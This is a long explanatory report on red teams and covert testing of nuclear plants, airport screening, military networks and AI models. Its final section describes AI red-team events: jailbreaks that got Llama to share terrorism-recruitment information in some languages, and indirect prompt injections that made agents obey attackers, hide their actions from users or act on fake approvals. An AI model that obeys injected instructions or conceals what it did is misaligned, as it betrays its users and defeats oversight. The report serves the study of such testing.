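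The NRC will no longer label a plant's performance "effective" or "ineffective". Until now, an ineffective result counted as a formal finding against the plant, though only at the lowest level of safety significance. Plants will still have to correct the weaknesses an exercise reveals, and inspectors will check a sample of the corrections.

In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the changes. He said that both sides would learn more if they stopped worrying about who had won, and that plant staff could make the scenarios more realistic. "They know their facilities better than we do," he said. He also denied that the NRC was giving up control.

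Dropping the labels has some merit. The National Training Center also avoids grades, so that visiting units have less reason to press for a weaker enemy. Plant owners had the same motive, and the staff paper says the labels led to disputes over the scenarios. But the center exists to train soldiers, while the NRC must also judge whether a plant can protect the public. The NRC is also giving owners more control over the attack as it drops the labels, so they will be more able to weaken the test even though they have less reason to. The staff paper warns that scenarios may vary in quality and that people may doubt the independence of a test that a plant helped to design.

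The NRC will spend much less time on force-on-force testing at each plant. Inspectors normally spend 393 hours per plant in each three-year cycle. The staff's estimates for the new version come to roughly 112 to 176 hours with a single exercise, depending on who writes the scenario. The actual reduction may be smaller, because the staff compared the usual hours under the old procedure with the minimum under the new one.

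In June 2026 the agency proposed a broader rule that would replace many detailed security requirements with performance standards, giving plants more choice in how to meet them. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates that the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. Performance standards can work well, but they make realistic tests more important because an inspector can no longer just check that a plant has every item on a list.

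Outsiders will find it harder to judge the results. Since 2004 the NRC has kept individual plants' security findings secret so that terrorists cannot pick out the weak ones. Its annual report to Congress will now no longer include formal exercise outcomes. The commissioners told staff to adjust their oversight promptly if plants' performance declines significantly. But without those outcomes, and with plants running their own exercises, the NRC may struggle to detect a decline.

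## Covert tests of airport security

The red team that tested airport security for the US government in the 1990s had more freedom than the attackers in the nuclear exercises, where plant owners had a say in who attacked them and how. It repeatedly beat the screeners. The officials who received its reports did not have to fix anything, so nobody needed to overturn its results the way exercise control did in Millennium Challenge 2002.

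### The red team of the 1990s

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created the team in 1990, two years after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Scotland. It had only four to eight agents at any time, and they covertly tested security at major airports in the United States and abroad. These details come from a letter to the President by the Office of Special Counsel (2003), the federal agency that handles disclosures by government whistleblowers.

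Airlines were then responsible for screening, and contractors did much of the work. Local FAA offices also tested the screeners, but these tests were part of the FAA's enforcement system, so the agency designed them to be fair to the airlines. The local testers placed a mock bomb in an uncluttered bag, where an X-ray operator could easily see it. The red team hid its mock bombs among clutter, as a terrorist might.

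Bogdan Dzakovic, a team leader from 1995, gave the most detailed public figures in his testimony to the 9/11 Commission, *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic* (Dzakovic, 2003). Readers can check some of these figures against the Special Counsel's letter.

| Test | Result according to Dzakovic | What the Special Counsel's letter adds |
|---|---|---|
| Checked baggage at a European airport, 1996 | 31 of 31 mock bombs got through | Same total for Frankfurt: 13, then 18 after a pause |
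| Checkpoints at US airports, 1998 | Screeners caught about 10% where local FAA offices had reported 90% | The FAA ordered the comparison; no rates given |
| Access controls at a US airport, 1998 | Team got in about 85% of the time | Lists such tests in 1994, 1995 and 1997, but not 1998 |
| Firearms, national study, undated | More than two-thirds got through | Nothing |

The Frankfurt figure is the most reliable. If screeners there had caught even one mock bomb in ten, they would have had only about a 4 percent chance of missing all 31. Dzakovic's broader claim that the team breached security "up to 90% of the time" gives a maximum, which is weak evidence of the team's average.

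### What investigators upheld

About a month after the September 11 attacks, Dzakovic filed a disclosure with the Office of Special Counsel. He alleged that FAA managers had suppressed the team's findings to protect the airlines. The Special Counsel sent the case to the Secretary of Transportation, who gave it to his department's inspector general.

The inspector general agreed that the team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence and that screening had not improved in any lasting way. The Special Counsel concluded that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the programme and created a substantial danger to the public. But the inspector general did not find that managers had deliberately covered up the results.

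The investigation showed how the red team's findings could be lost without anyone covering them up. The team sent its reports to FAA headquarters, which sometimes fined an airline or sent it a letter demanding corrections. Headquarters did not track whether anyone had fixed the problems, and it did not routinely share its letters with the red team or with the local offices that were supposed to follow up. There was no written procedure for using the team's reports.

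Dzakovic also said that managers had told the team not to return to airports with especially bad results. The inspector general rejected this, saying that retesting had never been part of the team's job. He found one return visit scheduled as a follow-up, but did not check whether the team's other return visits repeated tests that an airport had failed. Both sides therefore described a team that seldom went back to find out whether a fix had worked, and they disagreed mainly about why.

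In Frankfurt, the FAA had expected poor results because the X-ray machines produced blurry black-and-white images. According to the inspector general, the FAA wanted figures that would persuade Congress to pay for better machines. After the tests, a regional manager and his inspectors trained the airlines' screeners with X-ray pictures of the bags they had missed, and he met a senior German official. Nobody told the red team, which may be why Dzakovic testified that the FAA had done nothing. He was apparently wrong, but the training does not prove that screening improved, and he said the team never tested the airport again.

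The evidence on advance notice is harder to interpret. In August 1999 the team's manager told agents to contact the local FAA security manager before testing a type of explosives detector. He said agents had been finding machines out of order or without a trained operator. Dzakovic said screeners passed every test on his next two trips, then began failing as usual once he stopped giving notice. The inspector general found that the overall failure rate had risen slightly after the order. But some agents ignored the order, and Dzakovic said the team had also switched to test objects that were harder to recognise, so the overall rate can't show whether notice helped the screeners.

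His account of an airport in San Juan, Puerto Rico, is weaker. He told the commission that his manager had ordered him not to write a report after security broke down in a crowd of cruise passengers. The Special Counsel's letter records that he did write a report, and that he alleged only that he had to leave out an airline manager's damaging remark. A colleague who was there could not remember the remark.

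The inspector general had some stake in the findings, because Dzakovic had taken his concerns to the office before the attacks and, by his account, it had done nothing. Dzakovic also complained that investigators had not interviewed many of his witnesses. The Special Counsel asked the office follow-up questions and generally found its answers reasonable, but she did not accept the government's failure to say which senior managers were responsible.

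Honest managers might have made the red team effective if Dzakovic was right. But if the inspector general was right, the team could have been just as ineffective under honest managers, because the FAA had made nobody responsible for following each finding until the weakness was fixed. Neither account shows that better follow-up would have stopped the September 11 hijackers.

### A new agency with the same problem

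Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in 2001 and made it responsible for screening. Its head, Admiral James Loy, told the Special Counsel in February 2003 that "the days of the old FAA Red Team are gone". He promised immediate feedback to screeners, a system for tracking recommendations and a database for comparing each airport's results over time.

TSA also barred every former member of the red team from its new covert-testing unit, supposedly to prevent further mismanagement. The Special Counsel pointed out that the investigation had blamed senior managers, not the testers. By excluding them, the government discarded much of what a very small group of people had learned from a decade of permanent testing.

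The promised tracking did not work well. TSA's testers made 43 recommendations between March 2003 and June 2007, according to Nextgov's *TSA needs to improve undercover aviation security tests, GAO says* (2008). TSA's leaders were regularly briefed on the tests, but GAO found in 2008 that TSA had no systematic process for considering each recommendation or recording why its leaders had accepted or rejected it.

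The testers also did not record equipment failures. Officials explained that a mock weapon might have failed to set off an alarm because it was badly built, and that a failed test could have several causes. Both points are reasonable, but a database can include uncertain explanations. TSA replied in *News & Happenings* (2008) that it usually wrote more detailed explanations of failures than a database entry would allow. It added that the tests were meant to find weaknesses in the system and did not measure how good its officers were.

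Even independent testers had trouble keeping their methods secret. A message on a TSA network once described covert testers' appearance and tactics. Defense Daily reported in 2009 that a senior official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, that it had compromised his testing programme.

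### Sixty-seven failures in 70 tests

In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the DHS inspector general's office had got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The figure was leaked, and the official results were classified. According to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, Inspector General John Roth told Congress that neither he nor TSA was surprised, because TSA's own tests had already produced similar results.

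The Secretary of Homeland Security quickly reassigned TSA's acting head and ordered more training for screeners. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes one of the more specific changes that followed. In early 2016, TSA analysed covert tests by several teams, including the inspector general's, and then tried a new procedure at numerous airports. Passengers had to take electronics larger than a phone out of their bags, which gave screeners a clearer X-ray image. Detection improved in the trial, and TSA introduced the procedure nationwide. This is the best example in the airport case of covert testing leading to a fix whose effect was then checked.

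In 2017 the inspector general tested checkpoints again. According to International Airport Review, a source told ABC News that screeners had failed about 80 percent of the time. The figures are weak evidence that screening had improved since 2015, because both were leaked, the second came without a number of tests, and the two rounds may have used different weapons and hiding places. The inspector general's office told Congress in *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019) that it had found vulnerabilities in all four of its covert tests since 2014.

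### Nine weaknesses and one closure

In 2015 TSA also set up a process for assigning each serious weakness to an office responsible for dealing with it. By September 2018 its headquarters testers had submitted nine weaknesses. According to GAO's summary, the process had formally resolved none of them, and the chair of a U.S. House hearing repeated the figure in June 2019.

The details are slightly better for TSA, which had closed one of the nine after two years because the relevant office had changed its policy. Only three directly concerned the screening of passengers and bags. Of the eight still open, three had waited four to seven months for an office to take responsibility, and the oldest had been under review for two and a half years. Red teams that test military networks also leave behind long lists of unresolved findings.

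TSA officials said that some solutions needed new technology and cooperation among several offices, and that leadership changes had delayed others. They also used temporary measures while they worked on permanent ones. These are fair reasons for some fixes to take years, but they don't explain why it took seven months to decide who was responsible for one. TSA agreed that its process had no clear deadlines.

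TSA's definition of closure was also weak, because a vulnerability could be closed without anyone showing that the fix worked. Officials only had to judge the remaining risk acceptable. Testers might repeat the attack afterwards, but only in some cases.

GAO also found that test results depended on who ran the test. It compared detection rates from about 15,600 tests, some run by headquarters teams and others by TSA staff at the airports. At checkpoints, detection rates were consistently higher in the airports' own tests, by more than TSA considered acceptable. One screener told GAO that officers often recognised a local test because the testers always used the same bag. At another airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint. Screeners passed every local test that GAO watched but failed many of the headquarters tests. The FAA had found a similar gap in 1998, if Dzakovic's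 figures are right. TSA was still reporting the local results to the White House budget office every quarter.

The permanence of the headquarters testers had also caused a problem, because some had visited the same airports so often that screeners might recognise them. TSA responded by making testers wait before returning to an airport. They also began testing several checkpoints at once and leaving after the first round, before word could spread.

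TSA later carried out all nine of GAO's recommendations. According to GAO, an office must now take responsibility for a weakness and produce a plan within 60 days, and overdue cases go to TSA's leaders. In 2020 TSA introduced a national programme with specially trained testers and standard test items. These changes improve the process, but they do not show that TSA fixed the original nine weaknesses.

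### The shoe finding

The next major case showed that a deadline may not be enough. On 8 July 2025 Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, let passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. Joseph Cuffari, the DHS inspector general, reportedly found through covert testing that some body scanners could not scan shoes. He sent Noem an urgent warning on 26 August, according to *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*, a press release from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

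In September the department classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited access to 13 people. None of them was a TSA leader, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. Cuffari asked Noem to lift the restriction so that he could discuss the problem with TSA, which had to fix it, but she did not. His final report, issued on 1 November, gave TSA until 30 January 2026 to say whether it agreed and what it would do. TSA had not formally replied by late March.

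Noem had told Congress under oath that the department had carried out all the recommendations, but Cuffari said he had received no evidence of this. The department disputed the claims about its policy, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. It is also unclear how much TSA knew. According to Duckworth's office, TSA's acting head testified that she had read the report in November and agreed with it, but she may have read a version without the restricted finding.

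Cuffari's testers did not work for TSA, and the law required a reply to their findings within 90 days. But an inspector general, unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can only recommend changes.

DHS classifies detection rates and specific weaknesses for good reason, since a public list of what screeners miss would help an attacker. But secrecy also spares officials the embarrassment that might make them act, which was Dzakovic's main complaint in 2003. GAO's 2019 review suggests a compromise. It publicly reported how many weaknesses were open, for how long, and whether anyone was responsible for them, without describing how to exploit them.

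Duckworth wanted TSA to make passengers remove their shoes again until it had fixed the problem and the inspector general had tested the fix. In November 2026 the new Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, defended the shoes-on policy at a House hearing, saying it had never put travellers at risk (Price, 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing 'very concerning'*). Other layers of security may well make up for the scanners' limits, but the public can't check this while the test results are classified.

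## Cyber red teams in the US Department of Defense

The US military's cyber red teams used to attack networks for a week or two during an exercise, much as airport testers spend a few minutes at a checkpoint and leave. In 2014, several commands agreed to let them attack all year round, which makes it possible to compare short and long attacks on the same kind of target.

### Eligible Receiver

In June 1997, a red team led by the National Security Agency (NSA) attacked the Defense Department's computers in an exercise called Eligible Receiver. The team played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba, according to the National Security Archive. Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* reports that the attacks on power grids and emergency phone lines in eight cities were only a tabletop game, but the team did break into the computers of US Pacific Command.

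The attackers used only equipment and software that anyone could buy. SC Magazine, summarising a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reports that they got into the Pentagon's main command centre on the first day, and that many computers had very simple passwords or none. Hardly anyone knew about the exercise. According to the podcast Malicious Life, the NSA lawyer advising the team came under investigation for possible espionage after a colleague noticed his odd hours and encrypted phone.

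Finding flaws this basic did not require years of practice, but fixing them took longer. In early 1998 real intruders broke into military computers, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in a briefing that the intrusions confirmed the exercise's findings. The military still had no effective system for warning of an attack.

The exercise prompted the department to appoint a chief information officer, according to E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years*. The National Security Archive also credits it with leading directly to what became US Cyber Command, which slightly overstates the link because that command opened more than a decade later. The Department of Defense's declassified briefing *Eligible Receiver 97-1* proposed using red teams in commanders' regular exercises and checking that the solutions worked.

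### Permission to attack a live network

The department now has certified red teams in all the main services and some of its agencies. They include Air Force squadrons of "information aggressors", the network counterpart of the fighter aggressors at Nellis. In fiscal 2003 Congress told the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to assess network security every year during major exercises. DOT&E judges whether weapons and other systems work in realistic conditions, and reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. It pays for red teams to take part in the exercises but does not own them.

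A network attack usually happens in stages. The team first studies the target from outside and looks for a way in, such as a badly protected website or an employee who will open a deceptive email. Once it controls one computer, it looks for passwords that will give it access to more of the network. It often uses software already on the network, because defenders struggle to distinguish this from ordinary work. It can then do what an enemy would, such as copy plans, alter data or shut down a service.

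Because real forces depend on these networks, a red team needs formal authority to attack them, usually called ground rules or rules of engagement. For years, each event, network and team needed its own set. DOT&E's *FY15 Cybersecurity* describes how the paperwork delayed tests and preparations for exercises. *Pentagon Defines Scope, Authorities of Cyber Red Teams* (Edwards, 2024) reports that the department issued a general policy in 2024 on what its cyber red teams could do.

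Exercise controllers have to judge how a successful break-in would affect a military operation. In recent exercises, a leader from the cyber opposing force has helped them do this, for example by explaining how the loss of a service would affect the mission.

### A force that stays all year

In fiscal 2014, the leaders of Strategic Command, Cyber Command and Pacific Command approved standing ground rules for the Persistent Cyber Opposing Force. These rules let red teams operate throughout the year, according to DOT&E's *FY14 Cybersecurity*. The force organises existing certified teams for long operations, and an Army office manages it day to day.

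A team with one or two weeks has to move quickly, which makes it easier to notice and leaves little time to explore. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers fiscal 2023, explains that a team with more time can study the network quietly, find less obvious ways in, gain more privileges and wait for the best moment to act. It can also hand its access to the red team in a later exercise, so that team starts inside the network, as a patient enemy might.

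One operation in 2023 lasted about six months. Three red teams worked in several parts of the world, on networks belonging to the commands responsible for the Pacific and for military transport. The commands set objectives and assigned each team to particular parts of the network. The teams' targets came from intelligence about real threats.

The best evidence for this approach comes from its first years. In fiscal 2015, outside any test or exercise, the force found an important vulnerability in networks supporting Pacific Command. It gave the networks' managers the technical details, helped them find a solution and later confirmed that the problem was gone. According to DOT&E's *Cybersecurity*, which covers fiscal 2016, the force had by then found serious vulnerabilities that more than a decade of short exercises had missed, and those responsible had quickly dealt with them.

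This is stronger evidence than anything from Fort Irwin or the airports that long-running attacks find more than short ones. However, the testing office created the force and had reason to praise it. The details are also classified, so outsiders can't count the vulnerabilities or judge how serious they were. And the long operations differed from the earlier exercises in more than length, since they were more realistic and sometimes had better tools.

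The comparison also doesn't show that permanent teams are better than temporary ones, because standing red teams took part in both the short exercises and the long operations. The main difference was how long they could stay in the network. A temporary team with six months of access might have found many of the same flaws, although it would first have had to learn the network and get permission. In 2015 the persistent force already knew the network and had permission, so it supported other tests faster than an ordinary red team could have.

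### What exercise control would not allow

The standing ground rules gave red teams more time, but the commands still limited what the teams could do. In 2011 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered every command to test its critical missions under realistic cyberattack within three years. The commands let red teams into their exercises but did not make cyber defence a training objective, so they severely restricted the attacks. By the end of fiscal 2014 the testing office had not yet seen a command demonstrate a mission against an advanced cyber adversary.

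In that year's exercises, red teams could usually break in and copy information, but controllers usually stopped them from using it to affect the exercise. For example, a real enemy who stole a supply convoy's route could ambush the convoy. If a red team stole the route in an exercise, the convoy might still arrive safely, and its commander might never learn that the theft mattered. DOT&E warned that this could give the people in training a false sense of security.

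Organisers told the testing office that a serious cyberattack could distract from their other training objectives or make those objectives impossible to meet. General Kernan faced much the same problem at Millennium Challenge, where thousands of troops were waiting to practise their landings. Another reason for restraint was that shutting down a live network might endanger people or interrupt real operations.

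The testing office accepted some of these limits and proposed moving the most damaging attacks to cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of networks. To reward commands that allowed more realism, it planned to focus its fiscal 2016 assessments on them. Restrictions loosened somewhat over the years. By 2023 several commands wanted their exercises to resemble rehearsals for real missions, and controllers were including more of the effects of cyberattacks in the scenarios.

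Red teams still could not fully test some systems. In 2015 DOT&E urged the department to write contracts that would let it test commercial cloud services independently. By 2023 the department was moving classified data and critical missions to commercial clouds, and its main cloud contracts required such tests. But the companies gave testers only limited access to company infrastructure, which prevented independent assessments. Networks for controlling nuclear weapons were difficult to test because they lacked the capacity to support operations and testing at the same time. DOT&E was paying for a virtual copy of some older nuclear systems so that red teams could attack the copy instead.

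### Stronger defences and fewer experts

The defenders improved. In a 2014 exercise, Transportation Command quickly detected an attack by a red team of intermediate skill and stopped it from affecting missions. DOT&E described this as one of the few times a command had done so. By 2023, most of the commands and services DOT&E assessed had effective outer defences, but red teams that got past them still generally succeeded.

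DOT&E also reported that commands almost always did better in later assessments, which it attributed to the recommendations they had received. This is plausible, and the improvement is better evidence of learning than the Army has from Fort Irwin. But the scores also depend on the attackers' skill, and the red teams were losing many of their best people.

In 2009 the department had what DOT&E called an "enviable share" of master-level operators. Over the next seven years many of them left for private companies, often for higher pay and a more relaxed workplace, while demand for red teams inside the department more than doubled. The remaining operators were so busy that they had little time to train. In fiscal 2015 some could not provide complete reports, so defenders lacked information they needed to fix problems. Demand kept growing, and DOT&E's *FY18 Cybersecurity* counts more than 70 cybersecurity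 tests across 38 weapons and other procurement programmes in a single year.

The testing office tried to compensate by bringing in outside specialists with more advanced tools. In one 2015 exercise, improved defences were blocking the persistent force until two outside developers helped it get through. Without them, the command's defences would have looked better than they were against the enemy it was preparing for. By 2023 the red teams had lost many more experienced operators, and much of their skill with them, even though the units were permanent. DOT&E expected replacing those operators to take many years.

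### Weaknesses that nobody fixed

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the best-known public account of military cyber testers' findings, reports that between 2012 and 2017 they found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested. The testers often needed only simple tools. In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day.

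These tests probably missed many vulnerabilities. Lygaas, reporting on the study for the news site CyberScoop, quotes GAO's view that the known ones "likely represent a fraction" of the total because testing was so limited. He also mentions a system that kept out remote attackers but not insiders.

Programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic, according to IEEE-USA InSight. One objection was that testers sometimes received information or access that an outsider would not have. GAO replied that this help made up for testers having less time and money than a hostile state. GAO is right that a short test needs some such help to simulate a long attack. The persistent force needs less of it because it can spend months finding its own way in.

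*DOD Weapon System Cybersecurity* (Chitikila, 2019), a presentation on the study, lists discounting test results among the problems with the department's culture. Even programmes that accepted the results did not always fix the vulnerabilities. One had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. Officials said they had identified a solution, but a contractor's error kept it from being put in place. This was a single programme, so it does not show how many vulnerabilities the average programme fixed.

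A 2020 audit by the department's inspector general, DoD OIG, found that parts of the department had not consistently fixed vulnerabilities reported by cyber red teams or entered the unfixed ones in a formal plan. The inspector general told Southern Command, for example, to rank every unfixed vulnerability by risk, deal with the most dangerous immediately, and set a schedule for any it could not fix at once. The federal government's oversight website still lists four of the audit's recommendations as open.

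DoD OIG's *Summary of Reports and Testimonies Regarding Department of Defense Cybersecurity* lists 330 open cybersecurity recommendations at the end of September 2019, some dating from 2011. By August 2020, DoD OIG counted 459. These totals include all cybersecurity recommendations, and some of the increase may come from new audits, so they are a poor measure of how many red-team findings remained unfixed. A public count of those findings is difficult because the testing office's reports on individual commands are classified.

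The testing office had a better method, which it called "find-fix-verify". From fiscal 2014, its assessments included a separate period for repairs, when specialists advised the command on what to fix and how. Testers then checked the repairs. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, which covers fiscal 2020, counts 65 events devoted to fixing vulnerabilities since the programme began. More recently, attackers and defenders have worked side by side in some events, so system owners can fix problems almost as soon as the red team finds them. Like the airport testers whose findings went unresolved, the office could not order repairs, but it could return to check them and tell Congress about the wider problems.

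### The 2025 cut to the testing office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the testing office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff. He wrote that a review had found redundant, nonessential work that the law did not require and that made it harder to deliver weapons quickly. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless. He said such a small staff might be unable to oversee important programmes, which could leave troops with flawed equipment that nobody had properly tested.

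Hegseth's argument about duplication was reasonable, since the services have their own test agencies and red teams, but it is weaker for the cyber assessments. Congress ordered those assessments, and the testing office had coordinated teams from different services and persuaded commands to accept year-round attacks. GAO's findings also suggest that programme officials sometimes misjudge their own programmes' security.

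The published figures do not show an immediate collapse in the cyber work. This table compares fiscal 2023 with fiscal 2025, using DOT&E's account of 2023 and its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

| Activity | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments during exercises | 15 | 16 |
| Physical security assessments | 6 | 9 |
| Other network assessments, including tabletop exercises | 8 | 12 |
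| Persistent cyber operations | Supported 7 commands | 6 campaigns |

But fiscal 2025 was about two-thirds over when Hegseth gave the order, so most of this work may have been finished or under way before the cut. The categories also changed slightly between the two years. Figures for fiscal 2026 would be a better test of the cut's effect. In March 2026 the office still planned persistent operations for several commands that year.

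According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the same annual report, the office was planning a study ten months after the order to find out how "recent T&E workforce reductions" had affected testing across the department and where expertise was missing. The office also asked for more cyber red teams, with full staffing and better training.

The persistent force may lose some of its attackers as well. HigherGov's *Assessments and Evaluations Cyber Vulnerabilities* reports that the Army's fiscal 2026 budget removed all funding for its Acquisition Red Team, which had supported persistent operations at the commands the year before. The Army described the cut as a change in the programme's focus, and it may be unrelated to Hegseth's order.

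## One-off red-team exercises on AI models

Most public tests of AI models last between two days and a month, whereas the Pentagon's persistent force spent months inside the same networks. An organiser, usually a nonprofit or a company that runs contests, recruits the attackers and agrees with developers which models they may attack. It also lists forbidden results, such as a false claim about a politician or the release of someone's medical records. Participants try to produce those results, normally on a website built for the event, until time runs out. Judges decide which attempts worked, and the developers receive the findings. The organiser may publish a report before the team disbands.

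### Two and a half days at DEF CON

In August 2023 eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, let visitors to the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas attack their models. Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, described the event for the White House as the first public one of its kind. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, report 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations, or about eight conversations per person, with an average of nine messages in each.

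Participants chose from 21 challenges on a board like the one in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. According to KQED, they could earn 20 points by getting a model to defame a celebrity and 50 by getting it to show bias against a particular group. The organisers had therefore decided in advance which failures mattered and how much.

The headline figures count participants, so they don't measure how hard the models were to break. Eight short conversations gave most people little time to develop an attack. Staff from Google and Cohere, two of the companies under test, co-wrote the findings report. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes the report's authors as saying they worked independently, but they sent the report to all their partners for review before publishing it.

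The next year's challenge was more open. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* explains that participants looked for flaws missing from the model card, a document that describes what a model should do. This gave them more freedom but made the results harder to judge. A team of judges worked all weekend to assess every report by hand, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*.

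Sven Cattell, who leads the group behind the challenge, later concluded that the public cannot properly red-team a model while developers document its intended behaviour so poorly. Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* reports that the organisers wanted a permanent public system for recording AI flaws, like the one cybersecurity has had since 1999, so developers would not have to rely on occasional audits.

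### The CAMLIS exercise

The October 2024 exercise was much smaller and chose its testers by skill. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that had helped organise the DEF CON event, first ran an online qualifier with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards. Any adult living in the United States could enter. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. They tried to make one application reveal television spoilers, another give harmful food advice and a third invent travel information.

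The organisers invited testers from the top 30 to Arlington, Virginia, for an exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security. They split the testers into two teams, which attacked products from four companies. The testers also had to judge whether a NIST document, the Generative AI Profile, was a useful guide for red teaming. The document lists the risks of generative AI and suggests ways to reduce them. The exercise used six categories derived from it.

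Kennedy and colleagues do not name the companies or the government partner. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays reporting by WIRED, says the exercise was part of a NIST programme. It lists the targets as Meta's Llama model, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator and a security product from Robust Intelligence. It reports around 40 participants, who may include people other than the invited testers.

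In two days, testers found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards. For example, Llama shared information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other products disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The total does not show how serious each weakness was, how many attempts it took to find, or which product was weakest.

The testers also found some of the NIST categories too vague to use. When a category is vague, two judges can read it differently and disagree about whether the same answer counts as a failure. Kennedy and colleagues similarly consider popular lists of AI harms too general to apply in a particular country or workplace without more work.

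### The report that never came out

The team wrote a report on its attacks, but nobody published it. One tester noted in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that this was in January 2025, when the US government changed hands, and told readers to "draw your own conclusions". Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the aim was to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that officials disliked the report's connection to diversity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in whether AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction.

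The political explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is the timing and the word of anonymous sources. NIST and its parent, the Commerce Department, declined to comment. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden, so the problem may have started before the change of government. In July 2025 the new administration's AI plan called for the same kind of testing. It also ordered NIST to revise its risk framework to remove terms such as "misinformation", which does not address the vagueness that the testers had reported.

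Keeping the team together might not have got the report published. The Commerce Department's own AI testing centre is permanent, but it had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. The CAMLIS testers needed an agreement before the exercise that they could publish their findings after giving the companies time to fix the problems.

In October 2025, Kennedy and colleagues described how the exercise worked and called its results scientifically significant, but did not list them. The next month NIST published *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), a report on the wider pilot. It covers seven applications from five organisations and the three tasks about television, food and travel. In September 2026 NIST added a manual for planning similar evaluations.

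The pilot shows that it can be hard to judge whether an application has broken its rules, even when the subject is harmless. The spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information (NIST, 2025). In the larger of two sets of judgements, NIST's annotators found a violation 185 times, found none 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. These figures include ordinary conversations as well as attacks, so they aren't a success rate for the red team.

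### Prize competitions and a bug bounty

By 2025 the largest public events tested agents, which can use tools such as email and shopping sites. Many of the attacks were indirect prompt injections, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or web page. The agent may then obey the attacker instead of its user.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which has its own red team, sponsored a month-long competition that spring with several leading developers. Gray Swan (2025), which hosted it, counted 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. The scenarios included trying to get a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records and trying to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun for a user identified as 14. An automated judge made the first ruling, and participants could appeal to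 experts at the British and American government institutes.

Attackers in a competition broke all 22 models in every scenario, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Indirect attacks worked in 27.1 percent of sessions and direct ones in 5.7 percent. The organisers then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. Ten attempts were enough to break most models in nearly every scenario.

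The total of 62,000 is much larger than the number of separate weaknesses, because participants often reused an attack with small changes. The organisers also applied a stricter automated judge before selecting the 4,700, so some of the original successes may have been doubtful.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that Gray Swan ran in late 2025. This time every attack was indirect, and in nearly every scenario the agent's final reply also had to hide what the agent had done. Attackers again succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

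| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per successful attack | About $3 | About $5 |

The follow-up probably overstates the danger to deployed products. Attackers could see the whole conversation before the agent read their text, and the organisers asked developers to turn off additional filters. But each attacker had only one turn, and a real attacker might keep adapting to the agent's replies.

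A smaller competition with the University of California, Berkeley, produced 1,433 winning attacks. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports that many of them used the same trick in different settings. For example, a fake approval from an executive could fool an expenses assistant, and a similar one could make a supply agent order 50 times too much stock. Lambda, which helped run the competition, concludes that companies shouldn't test each kind of agent only in isolation.

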